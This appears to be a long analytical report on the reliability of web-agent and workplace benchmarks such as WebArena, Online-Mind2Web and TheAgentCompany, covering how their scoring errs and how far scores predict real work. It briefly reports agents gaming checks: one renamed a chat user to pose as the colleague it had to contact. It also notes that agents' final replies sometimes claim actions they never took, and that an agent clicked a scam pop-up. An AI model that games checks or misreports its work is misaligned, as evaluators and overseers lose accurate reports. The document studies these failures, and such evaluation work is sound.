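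*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) makes a similar argument for long programming tasks and adds that checkpoints help researchers tell whether an agent went wrong in planning, carrying out the plan or responding to feedback.

A simple calculation shows why partial credit might provide the early warning that Open Philanthropy wanted. Suppose that a task has ten steps, that an agent has the same chance of getting each one right, and that a single mistake ruins the task:

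| Steps right | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The share of tasks completed would barely change while the agent went from getting 50% of steps right to 70%. A modest further improvement would then seem sudden to someone who looked only at completed tasks, even though the share of steps right had been rising all along.

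I think this is a good reason for forecasters to want partial credit, but it shouldn't matter much to employers, because the agent in the table still fails nine tasks out of ten when it gets 80% of steps right.

The warning is also only as reliable as the link between partial credit and completed tasks. Further training in WebShop raised partial credit but not task completion, and on the longest *OSWorld 2.0* tasks, agents earned high partial scores while completing almost none of the tasks.

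### Measures that are easier to interpret

In its 2023 request for proposals, Open Philanthropy noted that an earlier set of agent tasks had only three grades: complete, partially complete and incomplete. Agents took hundreds of actions on the harder tasks, so it thought finer measures should be possible. It suggested using expert ratings, counting how often the agent needed human help, and starting the agent from a half-finished task to see whether it could complete the rest. Researchers have since tried versions of all three methods.

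An expert's rating can account for things a fixed formula misses, such as whether a buyer would mind the wrong colour. But two experts may mean different things by 60 out of 100, and neither number measures how many minutes of work remain. Recent benchmarks tend to replace the overall rating with a list of specific questions. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) reports that the designers of Odysseys, a benchmark of long web tasks, found that grading against such a list agreed more closely with human judgements than grading the whole attempt at once. This is evidence that lists make grading more accurate, but it doesn't show how much work a point on the list represents.

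Counting interventions comes closer to what an employer wants to know. *CowPilot* (2025) lets a person pause a web agent, take over for a few steps and then hand back control. It records the number of interventions, the steps taken by each side, and whether the agent or the person took the final step. The step counts are useful because an intervention can be anything from a single click to most of the task. But the counts don't include the time the person spends watching the agent for problems.

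*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) directly asked users about the value of their help. The researchers built PlowPilot, a browser extension that tries to predict when a user will want to step in. Participants did 10 standard tasks and 10 of their own choosing, then rated whether intervening had been worth the effort and whether they had finished faster than they would have alone. Across six such questions, PlowPilot's ratings were 36.8% better on average than those of an earlier collaborative agent. These are the right questions, but the study had only four participants and recorded their impressions instead of timing them.

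The third idea, starting from a half-finished task, has led to two recent benchmarks. *SecondChance* (2026) saves the state of a task just after an agent makes an error, then restores that state, along with everything the agent had seen, and tests whether an agent can recover. This separates agents that correct their mistakes from those that carry on, which a count of checkpoints may not do.

*SWE-Residual* (2026) gives programming agents the files that a previous agent left behind, and compares their results with those of agents that start the same task from scratch with the same budget. The agents that inherit the files should succeed more often if the files are useful, and less often if they are a hindrance, even if the first agent passed many checkpoints.

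A company could run the same experiment with its staff by giving some employees an agent's unfinished work, asking others to start from scratch, and timing both groups. The difference would show how many minutes the unfinished work saved or added. The employer's calculation requires that figure, which a partial-credit score can't provide.

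## Checking whether the reported score is accurate

A program marks the agent's work in WebShop, Mind2Web and WebArena, and it can be wrong in two ways. A false pass is a failed attempt that the program marks as a success, and a false fail is a successful attempt that it marks as a failure. If both are shares of all tasks, then

reported success rate = true success rate + false passes − false fails

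The two errors partly cancel, so a reported rate can be close to the true rate even if the program often marks individual tasks wrongly. The errors may also raise one agent's score and lower another's, which makes comparisons between agents unreliable.

### How WebArena marks an answer

The strictest of WebArena's three rules for comparing an agent's answer with the reference answer is exact match. When the task is to name the customer with the most cancellations, the answer has to be "Samantha Jones". Taken literally, the rule wrongly fails an agent that replies "The customer is Samantha Jones".

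The must-include rule accepts any answer that contains the required text. An agent looking up a customer by phone number has to give the name Sean Miller and his email address, in any wording, but an agent that copied out the shop's whole customer list would also pass. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) lists this among WebArena's faults. The program applies the same rule to some of the changes agents make on the sites. For the forum question about needing a car in New York, the required text is "a car in NYC", so a post in the same section offering to sell a car in NYC would pass.

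Under the third rule, a language model decides whether the answer means the same as the reference. Zhou and colleagues reported that GPT-4 was nearly perfect at this, but Zhu and colleagues found that the model had accepted a clearly wrong answer. The task was to work out how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The reference answer is 63 minutes, but the agent answered 45 minutes on foot and 8 by car, a total of 53.

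The model also accepted an empty reply as the answer to an impossible task. The percentages in the original WebArena paper imply that 36 of the 812 tasks are impossible, so an agent that only gave empty replies could score up to 4.4%. Google's text-bison-001, one of the language models in that paper, scored 5.05%.

Impossible tasks can inflate an agent's score even when the marking is right. When GPT-4 was told to stop if a task seemed impossible, it got 95 tasks right, including 28 impossible ones where stopping was the correct response. But it also gave up on more than half of the tasks that could be done, so it probably got some of the 28 right by luck.

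Zhu and colleagues estimate that WebArena's faults inflate scores by 1.4% to 5.2%. They examined ten agent benchmarks and found that seven had faulty checks for whether an attempt had succeeded. They recommend, among other things, testing an agent that does nothing. On the airline tasks of τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, such an agent passed 38%, more than an agent running on GPT-4o. Agents can also get high scores on some other benchmarks without doing the tasks.

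### What people found when they marked the same attempts

The most direct check is to have people mark the attempts as well. AgentRewardBench is a collection of 1,302 attempts by web agents with people's marks, and *An Illusion of Progress?* reprints its results. These are the success rates for the WebArena attempts, depending on who or what marked them:

| Model | People | WebArena's program | GPT-4o as judge |
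|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 30.8% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% | 52.6% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 18.4% | 27.6% |

WebArena's program gave every model a lower score than people did, while GPT-4o, used as a grader, gave every model a higher one. The program scored Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, but people scored it nine points below. The percentages fit about 78 attempts per model, which is a small sample, so the order of those two models is uncertain. The 24-point gap between Claude's scores from the program and from people is harder to attribute to sample size, because both marked the same attempts.

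When the program passed a WebArena attempt, people agreed 79% of the time. Out of 100 attempts by an average model, the program passed 26, and people agreed with about 21 of those passes. People counted 38 successes in total, so the program wrongly passed about five attempts and wrongly failed about 18.

GPT-4o mostly made the opposite error, passing attempts that people judged to have failed. People agreed with 70% of its passes, and it made about 14 false passes and four false fails per 100 attempts. Grading with a language model instead of a program would have raised the average score by 22 points without any improvement in the agents.

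Zhu and colleagues found that WebArena's scores were too high, but they were looking for ways wrong answers could pass. By the estimate above, correct attempts failed more than three times as often as wrong ones passed. People can also mark answers wrongly, for example by accepting one that leaves out something the task asked for, such as the email address.

### Repairing WebArena

For *WebArena Verified*, researchers audited all 812 tasks, corrected faulty checks and clarified ambiguous instructions, while keeping the original websites. They also replaced the must-include rule with comparisons suited to each type of answer, so two ways of writing the same duration can match. For tasks that involve changing something on a site, the new program checks the site's stored data.

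In *WebArena-Verified*, the repaired benchmark published by the software company ServiceNow, agents have to fill in a short form with what kind of task they did, whether it succeeded and what they found. ServiceNow explains that in tasks about reaching a page, this stops an agent from passing just because it ran out of steps while it happened to be on the right page. The documentation also lists separate codes for different failures, such as an item that doesn't exist or a lack of permission. An agent facing an impossible task has to choose one, so an empty reply should no longer pass.

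The researchers report about 11% fewer false fails on the one baseline agent they evaluated. If that is a relative reduction, a program that made 18 false fails per 100 attempts would still make 16. If it means 11 percentage points, the program would make only about seven. Either way, scores from the old and repaired versions are hard to compare, because an agent could gain several points just by switching.

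The researchers also selected a subset of difficult tasks, called WebArena Verified Hard. It originally had 137 tasks and cut the cost of testing by 83%. The current release has 258 tasks, nearly a third of the full benchmark, according to ServiceNow's *A verified version of the WebArena Benchmark* and *Hard Subset*. Of the 258 tasks, 48 involve more than one site. Because the subset has changed size, a score on it means little without the number of tasks.

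### When the reference answer is a recording

Mind2Web produces false fails for a different reason. Its program rejects workable steps that differ from the recorded ones. Even a few such errors matter a lot when the score counts whole tasks. Suppose that a tenth of the steps the program rejects would have worked. An agent with a reported step success rate of 52% should then have had 56.8%. For a task of average length, 7.3 steps, the chance of getting every step right would double from 0.8% to 1.6%, if the steps were independent.

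*ScribeAgent* (Shen, Jain and colleagues, 2024) shows how much this kind of result can depend on the scoring rule. The researchers trained language models on recordings of people using websites such as Salesforce and Amazon, then tested whether the models could predict the next step in other recordings. Their best model matched 33.0% of steps exactly, or 43.5% on an adjusted measure called calibrated exact match. Both scores used the same predictions, so the ten-point difference came entirely from the scoring. The test used the researchers' own recordings, so the adjustment for Mind2Web could be larger or smaller.

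Recordings also go out of date. *An Illusion of Progress?* checked 650 Mind2Web tasks against the live web and found that 47% were no longer possible or had an outdated recorded route. This doesn't change a score on the stored pages, but an agent can earn that score by reproducing routes that no longer exist on the live web.

### Testing on live websites

The same researchers then built Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 live websites. They kept 167 of the original Mind2Web tasks, rewrote 24, took 34 from another live benchmark and wrote 75 new ones. They graded difficulty by how many steps a person took, which gave 83 easy tasks (at most five steps), 143 medium (six to ten) and 74 hard (eleven or more).

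At least two people marked every attempt, and a third settled disagreements. The table shows the 2025 results alongside the WebVoyager scores that developers had reported for three of the agents. WebVoyager is an earlier set of 643 tasks on 15 live websites. The scores by difficulty come mostly from Steel's *Online-Mind2Web*, a list of published results. Operator's scores on medium and hard tasks are calculated from the averages for all six agents.

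| Agent | Easy | Medium | Hard | All 300 tasks | Reported on WebVoyager |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Operator | 83% | 58% | 43% | 61.3% | 87% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 90% | 49% | 32% | 56.3% | – |
| SeeAct | 60% | 25% | 8% | 30.7% | – |
| Browser Use | 55% | 27% | 8% | 30.0% | 89% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 57% | 20% | 15% | 29.0% | – |
| Agent-E | 49% | 27% | 7% | 28.0% | 73.2% |

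Browser Use's score fell by 59 points, and three of the newer agents did no better than SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024. Scores fell partly because WebVoyager was easy. The researchers built an agent that could only search Google, open one result and check whether the answer was there. It completed 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks, but only 22% of a similar sample from Online-Mind2Web. It completed about 3% of the hard tasks.

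*Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026) reports further problems, found when two people reviewed every WebVoyager task. More than 75 tasks contained fixed dates that had to be changed once they had passed. Developers chose the new dates in different ways, and a date several months ahead makes the agent click through more of a calendar. About 15% of the tasks hardly needed a web agent, because a language model might already know the answer or find it with one search. Some tasks were also vague. For example, "Book a highly-rated hotel" usually meant only finding one.

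Agent developers then made their own changes to the tasks. Browser Use's developers removed 55 tasks as impossible, though many were only difficult. Skyvern's developers changed a search for a five-star cookie recipe so that 4.5 stars was enough.

Browser Use's marking was also one-sided. An automatic judge marked the attempts first, and people then reviewed only those it had marked as failed or uncertain. Suppose an agent truly succeeds on 70% of tasks and the judge wrongly marks 20% of the successes and 20% of the failures. The judge alone would report 62%, which is too low. If people then corrected all the false fails but left the false passes, the reported rate would be 76%, which is too high.

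Akkil and colleagues rewrote the benchmark as 535 tasks. Each task names the website to use, and a program sets the dates relative to the day of the test. Operator completed 68.6% of the tasks, compared with the 87% OpenAI had reported. Its success rate ranged from 100% on Apple's website to 35% on Booking.com.

The new version also replaced some easy tasks with harder ones, but this can explain only part of the drop. If Operator had passed all the easy tasks, which made up 15% of the total, and then failed every replacement, its score would have fallen to about 72%. The rest of the drop must have other causes, such as stricter marking or OpenAI's decision to leave out some tasks. Akkil and colleagues weren't neutral, because they work for Emergence AI, which makes the competing Agent-E, but they published their tasks and marking guidelines for others to check.

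### Who marked the best scores

Web agents have become much better at errands of this kind since those tests. In early 2025 the best agent failed almost four tasks in ten. Handoff, an agent from the company Hark, has the highest score on the human-marked list in Careerflow's *Assessing the Real State of Web Agents*. It scored 97.67%, or 293 of the 300 Online-Mind2Web tasks, one more than Yutori's Navigator. The makers of another agent, Blink, report a perfect score.

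Careerflow's reviewers marked these attempts. OSU NLP Group's *Online-Mind2Web Leaderboard* confirms that the benchmark's creators have outsourced the human marking. Several reviewers judge each attempt, and a quality check follows. The agent's developer pays Careerflow $3,500 for the full set, and part of the fee goes to the laboratory. Being paid by the developer creates a temptation to mark leniently, as it does for auditors paid by the companies they audit. There is no evidence that Careerflow has done so, but the scores would be more convincing if a second group marked a sample of the attempts.

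The tasks are also public. The laboratory asks developers not to train on them, but a developer can still improve an agent by studying its failures on these 300 tasks. The researchers left out websites with strong protection against bots, so a score of 97.67% is weak evidence of how well the agent would work on sites that try to keep agents out.

Many other published scores come from automatic judges. The benchmark's own judge, WebJudge, uses a language model to list what the task requires, pick out the important screenshots and decide whether the agent succeeded. Its best version without special training agreed with human judgments on 85.7% of attempts. The laboratory tells developers not to show the judge the agent's final reply, because these replies sometimes report actions the agent didn't take, which may mislead the judge.

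The choice between people and WebJudge can change the order of the agents, as these results from Steel show:

| Agent | Marked by people | Marked by WebJudge |
|---|---|---|
| Navigator (an earlier version) | 78.7% | 64.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 69.0% | 57.3% |
| Claude 4.0 | 61.0% | 47.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 55.0% | 59.3% |

People rated Claude 4.0 above Claude 4.5, but WebJudge rated Claude 4.5 almost 12 points higher. Some developers use neither human graders nor WebJudge. Browser Use reported 97.0% with a judge it designed itself, and OpenAI reported 93.0% for GPT-5.4 without publishing the data from the attempts. Both scores may be accurate, but readers can't compare them with Handoff's as if the same people had graded all three.

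Published costs need checking too. Princeton University, which tests agents on the same tasks, warned on its *Online Mind2Web* page in October 2026 that the costs it had listed were too high because its software had counted some of the models' responses twice. An employer who used those figures would have underestimated the savings from an agent.

### Websites that don't load properly

WebArena's sites run on the researchers' own machines and nearly always work. *WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) tested how agents perform when sites fail. A program between the agent and the website could delay a page or replace it with an error message. All the agents ran on GPT-4o.

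| Test | No errors | Network errors | Network errors, with advice to refresh the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (660 tasks) | 12.4% | 3.7% | 7.1% |
| REAL (112 tasks on copies of popular sites) | 17.0% | 4.5% | 3.6% |
| WebVoyager (643 tasks) | 42.0% | 2.0% | 41.0% |

On WebArena, the agent often declared the task impossible when it saw the error, where a person would probably have tried again. Advising the agents to refresh the page almost completely solved the problem on WebVoyager, recovered part of the loss on WebArena and did not help on REAL. So the failures came partly from the agents' instructions, and developers can prevent some of them with a small change to those instructions.

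These results measure how well agents handle errors but not how often errors occur. If a network error occurred in one task in 50, the WebArena agent's average would fall only from 12.4% to 12.2%. For ordinary web use, a score from a test without errors is therefore only slightly too high. The difference matters more to a company whose internal software fails every day.

A more serious gap is that an agent can get a perfect score on the original WebArena without having to resist a hostile page. Kara and colleagues showed agents a pop-up that offered free bitcoin and led to a different website. The agent running on GPT-4o clicked it in 109 of 112 tasks. These were older models, and newer ones may be more careful.

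*StressWeb* (2026), a newer benchmark, introduces controlled disruptions into the website so that researchers can change one condition and see whether that makes the agent fail. This is better than guessing the cause from a list of failed tasks.

### Simulated shops and real ones

WebShop's transfer test is good evidence that scores from simulated sites have some value for predicting performance on real ones, though the drop from WebVoyager to Online-Mind2Web might suggest otherwise. Yao and colleagues' agent did almost as well on the real Amazon as in the simulation, without any further training.

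Both the agent and people did worse on eBay. The agent's success rate was 49% of people's in the simulation, 42% on Amazon and 53% on eBay. With only 100 purchases on each real site, these differences could easily be chance. The agent seems to have succeeded about half as often as people in all three shops.

The test covers one simple skill, which works much the same way in most online shops. Online-Mind2Web includes tasks on government, finance and travel sites, where an agent may have to use an unfamiliar calendar or filter. *An Illusion of Progress?* reports that 57.7% of Operator's failures in its error analysis involved filtering or sorting. A simulation predicts performance on the real web better when the real task needs the same few operations.

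### Which errors raise a score and which lower it

Most of these errors push a score in a predictable direction, and a reader can ask whether anyone has looked for them.

| Source of error | Usual effect on the score | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| The program accepts an answer with too much in it | Raises it | Submit an answer that lists everything |
| The program accepts an empty answer | Raises it | Run an agent that does nothing |
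| A web search is enough to complete the task | Raises it | Run an agent that can only search |
| People review only the failed attempts | Raises it | Review a sample of the passes too |
| Pages in the test always load | Raises it slightly | Cause errors on purpose |
| The program rejects a correct answer in different words | Lowers it | Have people mark the failed attempts |
| The program accepts only the recorded route | Lowers it | Try the rejected steps on a working site |
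| The website has changed since someone wrote the task | Lowers it | Have a person attempt the task |
| A language model marks the attempts | Either | Compare its marks with people's |

Human marking suggests that WebArena's original scoring program gave scores that were too low on balance, at least for 2025 models. Mind2Web's task success rate is probably too low as well. It is less clear whether its step success rate is too high or too low, because the program rejects some workable steps but also gives the model the human's earlier actions. Developers' reported WebVoyager scores were generally too high.

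Correcting all of these problems would settle only the first of the six steps from a score to economic impact. In the earlier illustration, being certain that the score is accurate would raise the chance that the whole argument holds from 26% to 33%. Better marking wouldn't affect the other five steps, which depend on what the tasks are and what firms do with the agents. For example, one Online-Mind2Web task is to open the reviews of a recipe with beef sirloin. Careerflow's reviewers can establish beyond doubt that an agent has done this, but hardly anyone has a job that consists of such tasks.

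## Building a benchmark from the tasks of real jobs

Benchmark designers can start from a list of occupations instead of a list of websites. Xu and colleagues did this for TheAgentCompany, which puts an agent to work in a simulated software firm. Several of them had also built WebArena, which started from websites. Open Philanthropy supported TheAgentCompany through its 2023 request for proposals, with a grant of $547,452 to Carnegie Mellon University for a benchmark of web-based tasks in the work of software engineers, managers and accountants. Graham Neubig, a professor there and an author of both benchmarks, led the research.

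### Choosing the jobs

Xu and colleagues looked in O\*NET for occupations with many workers, then estimated how much each was worth to the economy by multiplying the number of workers by the median salary. General and operations managers, registered nurses, software developers and financial managers all ranked high. They dropped nursing and other jobs with a lot of physical work, because the agent can only use a computer. They then chose a software company as the setting, since it would employ people in several of the remaining occupations.

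The ranking influenced which occupations the benchmark includes, but not how many tasks each one has. Software engineering has 69 of the 175 tasks and finance has 12. An agent that completed only the software engineering tasks would score 39%, while one that completed only the finance tasks would score 7%. Computing jobs make up 7.6% of US employment, so the benchmark still leans heavily towards software engineering, the work its authors know best.

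### Building the company

The tasks came from O\*NET's lists, the authors' experience and brainstorming with language models. Ten working software engineers helped write the engineering tasks. Two other professionals contributed to the project management and data science tasks, and two senior human resources and administrative staff helped with the remaining office tasks, including finance.

The simulated firm has four internal websites: GitLab for code, ownCloud for shared files, Plane for tracking projects and RocketChat for messages. Any research group can run them on its own machines. Xu and colleagues filled them with their own documents and data from real software projects. The agent also has a workspace like an employee's laptop, with a browser and a command line for running programs.

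A language model plays the agent's 17 colleagues, each with a name, a job and a list of responsibilities. In one task the agent has to arrange a meeting between Emily Zhou, who is free on Wednesday and Thursday, and Liu Qiang, who is free only on Thursday. In another, the equipment a colleague wants costs more than the department's budget, and the agent has to persuade the colleague to ask for less.

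Xu et al. examined the 41 tasks in an early version that involved role-played colleagues and found only one attempt that had gone wrong because of the role-playing. There may be more errors. In one conversation they print, a colleague says Chen Xinyi is on the frontend team, but the company's staff list has her as the human resources manager. The mistake did no harm there, but a similar one could in a task about who has to approve something.

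For each task, the researchers wrote checkpoints and programs to test them. Whoever wrote a task had to supply screenshots showing that a correct attempt earned full marks, and the lead authors reviewed the code. People then rechecked every task, and someone who hadn't written the tasks reviewed how many points each checkpoint was worth. These checks are better at catching programs that fail good work than programs that pass bad work, because the screenshots only cover correct attempts.

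This work took 20 people more than two months and about 3,000 hours, or 17 hours per task. The grant comes to about $3,100 per task, though it may also have covered other research. At 15 cents each, all 12,087 of WebShop's instructions would have cost about $1,800, not counting the cost of building WebShop itself. The difference in cost helps explain why so many benchmarks consist of errands.

### Filling in a tax form

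One finance task is to complete a section of IRS Form 6765, which US companies use to claim a tax credit for research. The agent has to:

1. find the company's financial records and the form's instructions on ownCloud
2. get the research wages from a file in its own workspace
3. message the finance director, David Wong, about anything ambiguous
4. answer the section's 16 questions and save the form under a given name.

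Getting all 16 answers right earns five points, and asking Wong about two ambiguous questions earns three. An agent that guesses those two answers correctly without asking him gets five of the eight points. Its score is 0.31, because TheAgentCompany halves the credit for unfinished tasks.

This is much closer to paid work than "Cancel order 3021". The agent has to combine several sources, follow professional rules and notice what it doesn't know. But the instructions do some of the agent's work by listing where the files are and whom to ask. The wages file is also labelled as research wages, so someone seems to have decided which employees' work counts as research. In a real company, the accountant might have to decide that and defend the answer to the tax authorities.

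### The scores since 2025

Gemini 2.5 Pro's 30.3% was the best result in the 2025 version of Xu and colleagues' paper. In *TheMCPCompany*, Esfandiarpoor, Bach and colleagues (2025) adapted the same tasks for agents that used tools instead of a browser. Tools are ready-made commands, such as one for sending a message. The newest results are from *Is Bash All You Need?* (September 2026), which compares ways of connecting an agent to a company's software.

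| Year | Model | How it used the software | Tasks completed | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Browser | 30.3% | $4.20 |
| 2025 | GPT-5 | Browser | 40.0% | $2.20 |
| 2025 | GPT-5 | Searched for tools among more than 18,000 | 42.3% | $0.85 |
| 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Received the right tools for each task | 48.0% | $7.17 |
| 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Only a set of 60 tools | 24.1% | $1.20 |
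| 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Command line | 50.6% | $0.37 |

Between the first row and the last, the cost per completed task fell from about $14 to 73 cents, and the success rate rose by 20 points. But Opus 4.8 gained 26 points just by switching from the tools to the command line, so a low score may partly reflect an awkward way of connecting the model to the software.

The rows aren't strictly comparable. The 2026 study used 174 tasks instead of 175, and it simulated coworkers with GPT-5, whereas Xu et al. used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 may also do better. But a model that could complete about half of these tasks for 37 cents each would be useful to a real firm if someone could quickly tell which tasks it had completed.

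### Why paperwork went worse than programming

Because the tasks belong to departments, TheAgentCompany can show which kinds of work an agent does badly. These are the results for the two best models in Xu and colleagues' paper:

| Department | Tasks | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project management | 28 | 39% | 43% |
| Software engineering | 69 | 38% | 30% |
| Human resources | 29 | 34% | 28% |
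| Data science | 14 | 14% | 14% |
| Administration | 15 | 13% | 13% |
| Finance | 12 | 8% | 0% |
| Other | 8 | 13% | 13% |

Gemini completed 26 of the 69 engineering tasks but only three of the 27 in administration and finance. A gap that large would be unlikely if the model were equally good at both kinds of task, but the 12 finance tasks are too few to measure its ability in finance precisely.

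This result would probably surprise most people, since programming takes more training than filling in spreadsheets and collecting information from colleagues. Xu and colleagues suggest that AI developers have focused on programming, which has prominent benchmarks and plenty of public training data, while companies keep their administrative and financial records private.

The gap between departments may be due as much to the software as to the subject. Gemini completed 13% of the tasks that used ownCloud, where the office documents are, compared with 34% of those that used GitLab and 41% of those that used Plane. When Esfandiarpoor and colleagues gave agents the right tools instead of a browser, the completion rates of six models rose by about 13 percentage points on average. This fits the idea that clumsy web pages caused many of the failures, but the tools replaced all four websites, so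 the result doesn't show how much of the gap was due to ownCloud.

Agents did about as well in project management and human resources as in engineering, so the difference isn't simply between programming and office work either. An employer would want to know about the difference before having an agent do the accounts. WebShop, Mind2Web and WebArena could not have shown it, because none of them has tasks from a finance department.

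An agent also cheated on a task that required contacting a colleague. It couldn't find the person it was supposed to question on RocketChat, so it gave another user that person's name. The same trick would earn three points on the tax form if the scoring program only checked for a message to someone called David Wong.

### What its authors warn about

Xu and colleagues kept the tasks fairly straightforward so that programs could grade most of them. The benchmark has no tasks such as thinking of a new product or designing the structure of a large system. They acknowledge that they chose the tasks mostly by introspection, so the tasks may differ from what companies actually do. Two experienced administrators are a small sample of office workers, though they can describe a lot of office work.

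The benchmark also has no human score. People completed every task to make sure it was possible, but the researchers didn't record how a typical employee performed. They say a task can take from ten minutes to several hours, and they couldn't afford to recruit enough people with the right backgrounds. If the average task took an hour and three people earning $60 an hour attempted each one, the total would be $31,500, or about 6% of the grant, before the cost of recruiting and grading. Without a human baseline, readers can't tell whether 50.6% is far below a new employee's score or close to it.

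Xu and colleagues caution against using the benchmark alone to judge whether a job is at risk of full automation, because it doesn't cover all the tasks of any occupation. They think it can help show whether agents could speed up or automate particular tasks within a job. An errand benchmark usually can't support even this narrower claim.

### Two sets of advice for designers

Wang and colleagues, who matched 43 benchmarks to O\*NET, recommend wider coverage, more realistic tasks and more detailed grading. They suggest that a new benchmark either focus on neglected fields with a lot of computer work, such as management and law, or cover many fields at once. They prefer tasks written by people, but say that designers who have to generate tasks automatically should start from combinations of knowledge and skills that occur in real jobs. They like grading with checkpoints but consider checkpoints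 expensive to write, so they propose recording people as they work and having software turn the recordings into checkpoints.

Hua, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, are more concerned with what a score leaves unchecked. They ask designers to report four things about each task: the work activity, the setting, the product the work requires and the parts of that product that the grading examines. For two tasks discussed here, the record might look like this:

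| | "Cancel order 3021" | The tax form |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Record-keeping | Record-keeping and analysis |
| Setting | A store-management system, with the agent logged in as the owner | Company files, the form's instructions and a simulated finance director |
| Required product | A cancelled order | A completed section of the form |
| What the grading examines | The state of the site | The 16 answers, and whether the agent asked the director |
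| What it doesn't examine | Whether the customer knows | Whether anyone can trace the figures to their sources |

Hua and colleagues distinguish two kinds of omission in grading. An evaluation gap is a failure to grade something that the task or the benchmark's own claims require, and the designers should fix it. When the omitted thing matters only in the wider job, the omission is a scope boundary, and the designers need only avoid claiming too much. Both omissions in the last row of the table are scope boundaries, because neither task requires what was left out.

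Hua and colleagues examined 25 public tasks from APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark, for evaluation gaps. In one task, the agent has to write a program that uploads a file of users to online storage. Six tests check, among other things, that the program runs and leaves a correctly formatted file in the right place. Hua and colleagues wrote three faulty programs that passed all six tests: one uploaded five made-up users, one uploaded only the first row and one scrambled every email address. One added test that compared the uploaded rows with the original file caught all three.

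They concluded that 13 of the 25 tasks had a gap of this kind. They judged most of these by reading the tests and confirmed two by running faulty programs. Two researchers working independently had agreed on 21 of the 25 tasks, so a few classifications were debatable. Eleven of the 13 tasks with a gap required a product with many records, while ten of the 12 without one required only a single record or value.

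This finding is a problem for anyone who wants more realistic benchmarks, because realistic work can be harder to score. A program can check a cancelled order by looking at one status, but a report may have hundreds of figures, and a program that checks only a few can pass bad work. The errand benchmarks are easier to score, although WebArena's scoring programs had many faults.

### Where the advice agrees and conflicts

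Both groups use O\*NET to relate tasks to work, and both think that a single pass-or-fail result can hide too much, but they disagree about which activities to list. Wang and colleagues use O\*NET's 41 general activities and include physical work. Hua and colleagues made their own list of 18 after leaving out occupations that need little preparation and most physical work and routine clerical duties. Their list may suit professional work better, but the clerical duties they removed are probably the closest paid equivalent of many web errands.

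They also differ on whether a narrow benchmark needs fixing. Wang and colleagues want designers to cover more of the economy, while Hua and colleagues accept a test of one component if nobody presents it as a test of a whole job. By the second standard, WebShop doesn't need fixing, though some readers draw the wrong conclusions from it.

The two approaches can also lead to different checkpoints. In one of TheAgentCompany's project management tasks, an agent earns one point for opening the analytics page in Plane, three for collecting the right figures and one for posting a summary. The first point helps a researcher see where an agent got stuck, as Wang and colleagues would want. A list of required products would leave that point out, because a manager who needs the summary doesn't care which page the agent opened. Checkpoints made from recordings could also penalise good routes that the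 recorded person didn't take, as Mind2Web does. *OSWorld 2.0* avoids much of this by comparing the computer's final state with all the checkpoints, whatever order the agent worked in.

### Work-sample tests

Employers face a similar problem when hiring, and one solution is a work-sample test, in which an applicant does a piece of the job, such as drafting a letter or repairing a machine. Personnel psychologists study how well the results predict performance after hiring. TheAgentCompany is a work-sample test for agents, but nobody has compared its scores with the same agents' later performance in a real company.

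Hua and colleagues mention this research only briefly, and build their framework mainly on studies of how people organise work and on validity theory. But they draw from it a useful distinction between direct claims and forecasts. A benchmark can support direct claims about a job if it samples the job's tasks and grades the real products. A simpler test can support a forecast if it has been shown to predict performance in that field. WebArena's scores could therefore be good evidence about office work, even though its tasks are errands, if those scores predicted how well agents do in offices.

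A work sample can mislead if it contains only the easy parts of a job. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues also wrote 17 tasks for Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service for businesses. GPT-5 completed nine of the ten tasks that needed one specific action, such as deleting a particular resource, but only one of the seven that involved several connected services, such as repairing a broken application. Success on the simple actions might be a fair sign that a person has been trained on the whole system, but that inference is much riskier with an agent.

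### What each choice costs

*WorkBench Revisited* uses office tasks generated from templates, with ten tasks per template. Templates make it easy to build a large benchmark, and programs can check the results. But Claude Opus 4.8 completed 89% of those tasks, compared with about half of TheAgentCompany's, so the template-based benchmark has much less room left to measure progress.

Most ways of making a benchmark more realistic cost money, reproducibility or objectivity:

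| Choice | What it adds | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| People write each task | Details that a template would miss | Money: about 17 hours per task in TheAgentCompany |
| A language model plays colleagues | Asking, explaining and negotiating | Reproducibility: another model may give different answers |
| The agent uses a real commercial service | Problems that a simplified copy leaves out | Reproducibility: the provider can change the service |
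| A language model grades the work | Tasks that end in a report or an email | Objectivity: the grader may have its own biases |
| The designers hide and replace tasks | Less chance that developers train on them | Money for new tasks, and fewer chances for outsiders to find faults |

Designers can reduce some of these drawbacks. A language model helps to grade 51 of TheAgentCompany's 175 tasks, but only when a simpler keyword search fails. Xu and colleagues dismiss the main concerns about this but don't report how often the model's grades match people's. *OSWorld 2.0* goes further by testing each grading prompt on correct results and on similar-looking wrong ones, and by limiting language models to about 12% of the total score.

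A benchmark can also keep only some of its tasks secret. Snorkel AI's *Knowledge Work* describes a benchmark whose official scores come from private tasks. About every six months, some of these tasks are made public and older public ones are retired. Outsiders can then inspect past tasks, but changes in scores may partly reflect the new mix of tasks.

### A checklist for a proposed benchmark

1. Which occupations do the tasks come from, and are there enough tasks in each to say anything about it?
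2. Did people who do the job write the tasks, or at least check them?
3. Does the agent have to work out what to do and whom to ask, or do the instructions tell it?
4. What would an employer expect to receive at the end, and which parts of that does the grading examine?
5. Has anyone submitted deliberately bad work to see whether it fails?
6. How well do qualified people do on the same tasks, and how long do they take?
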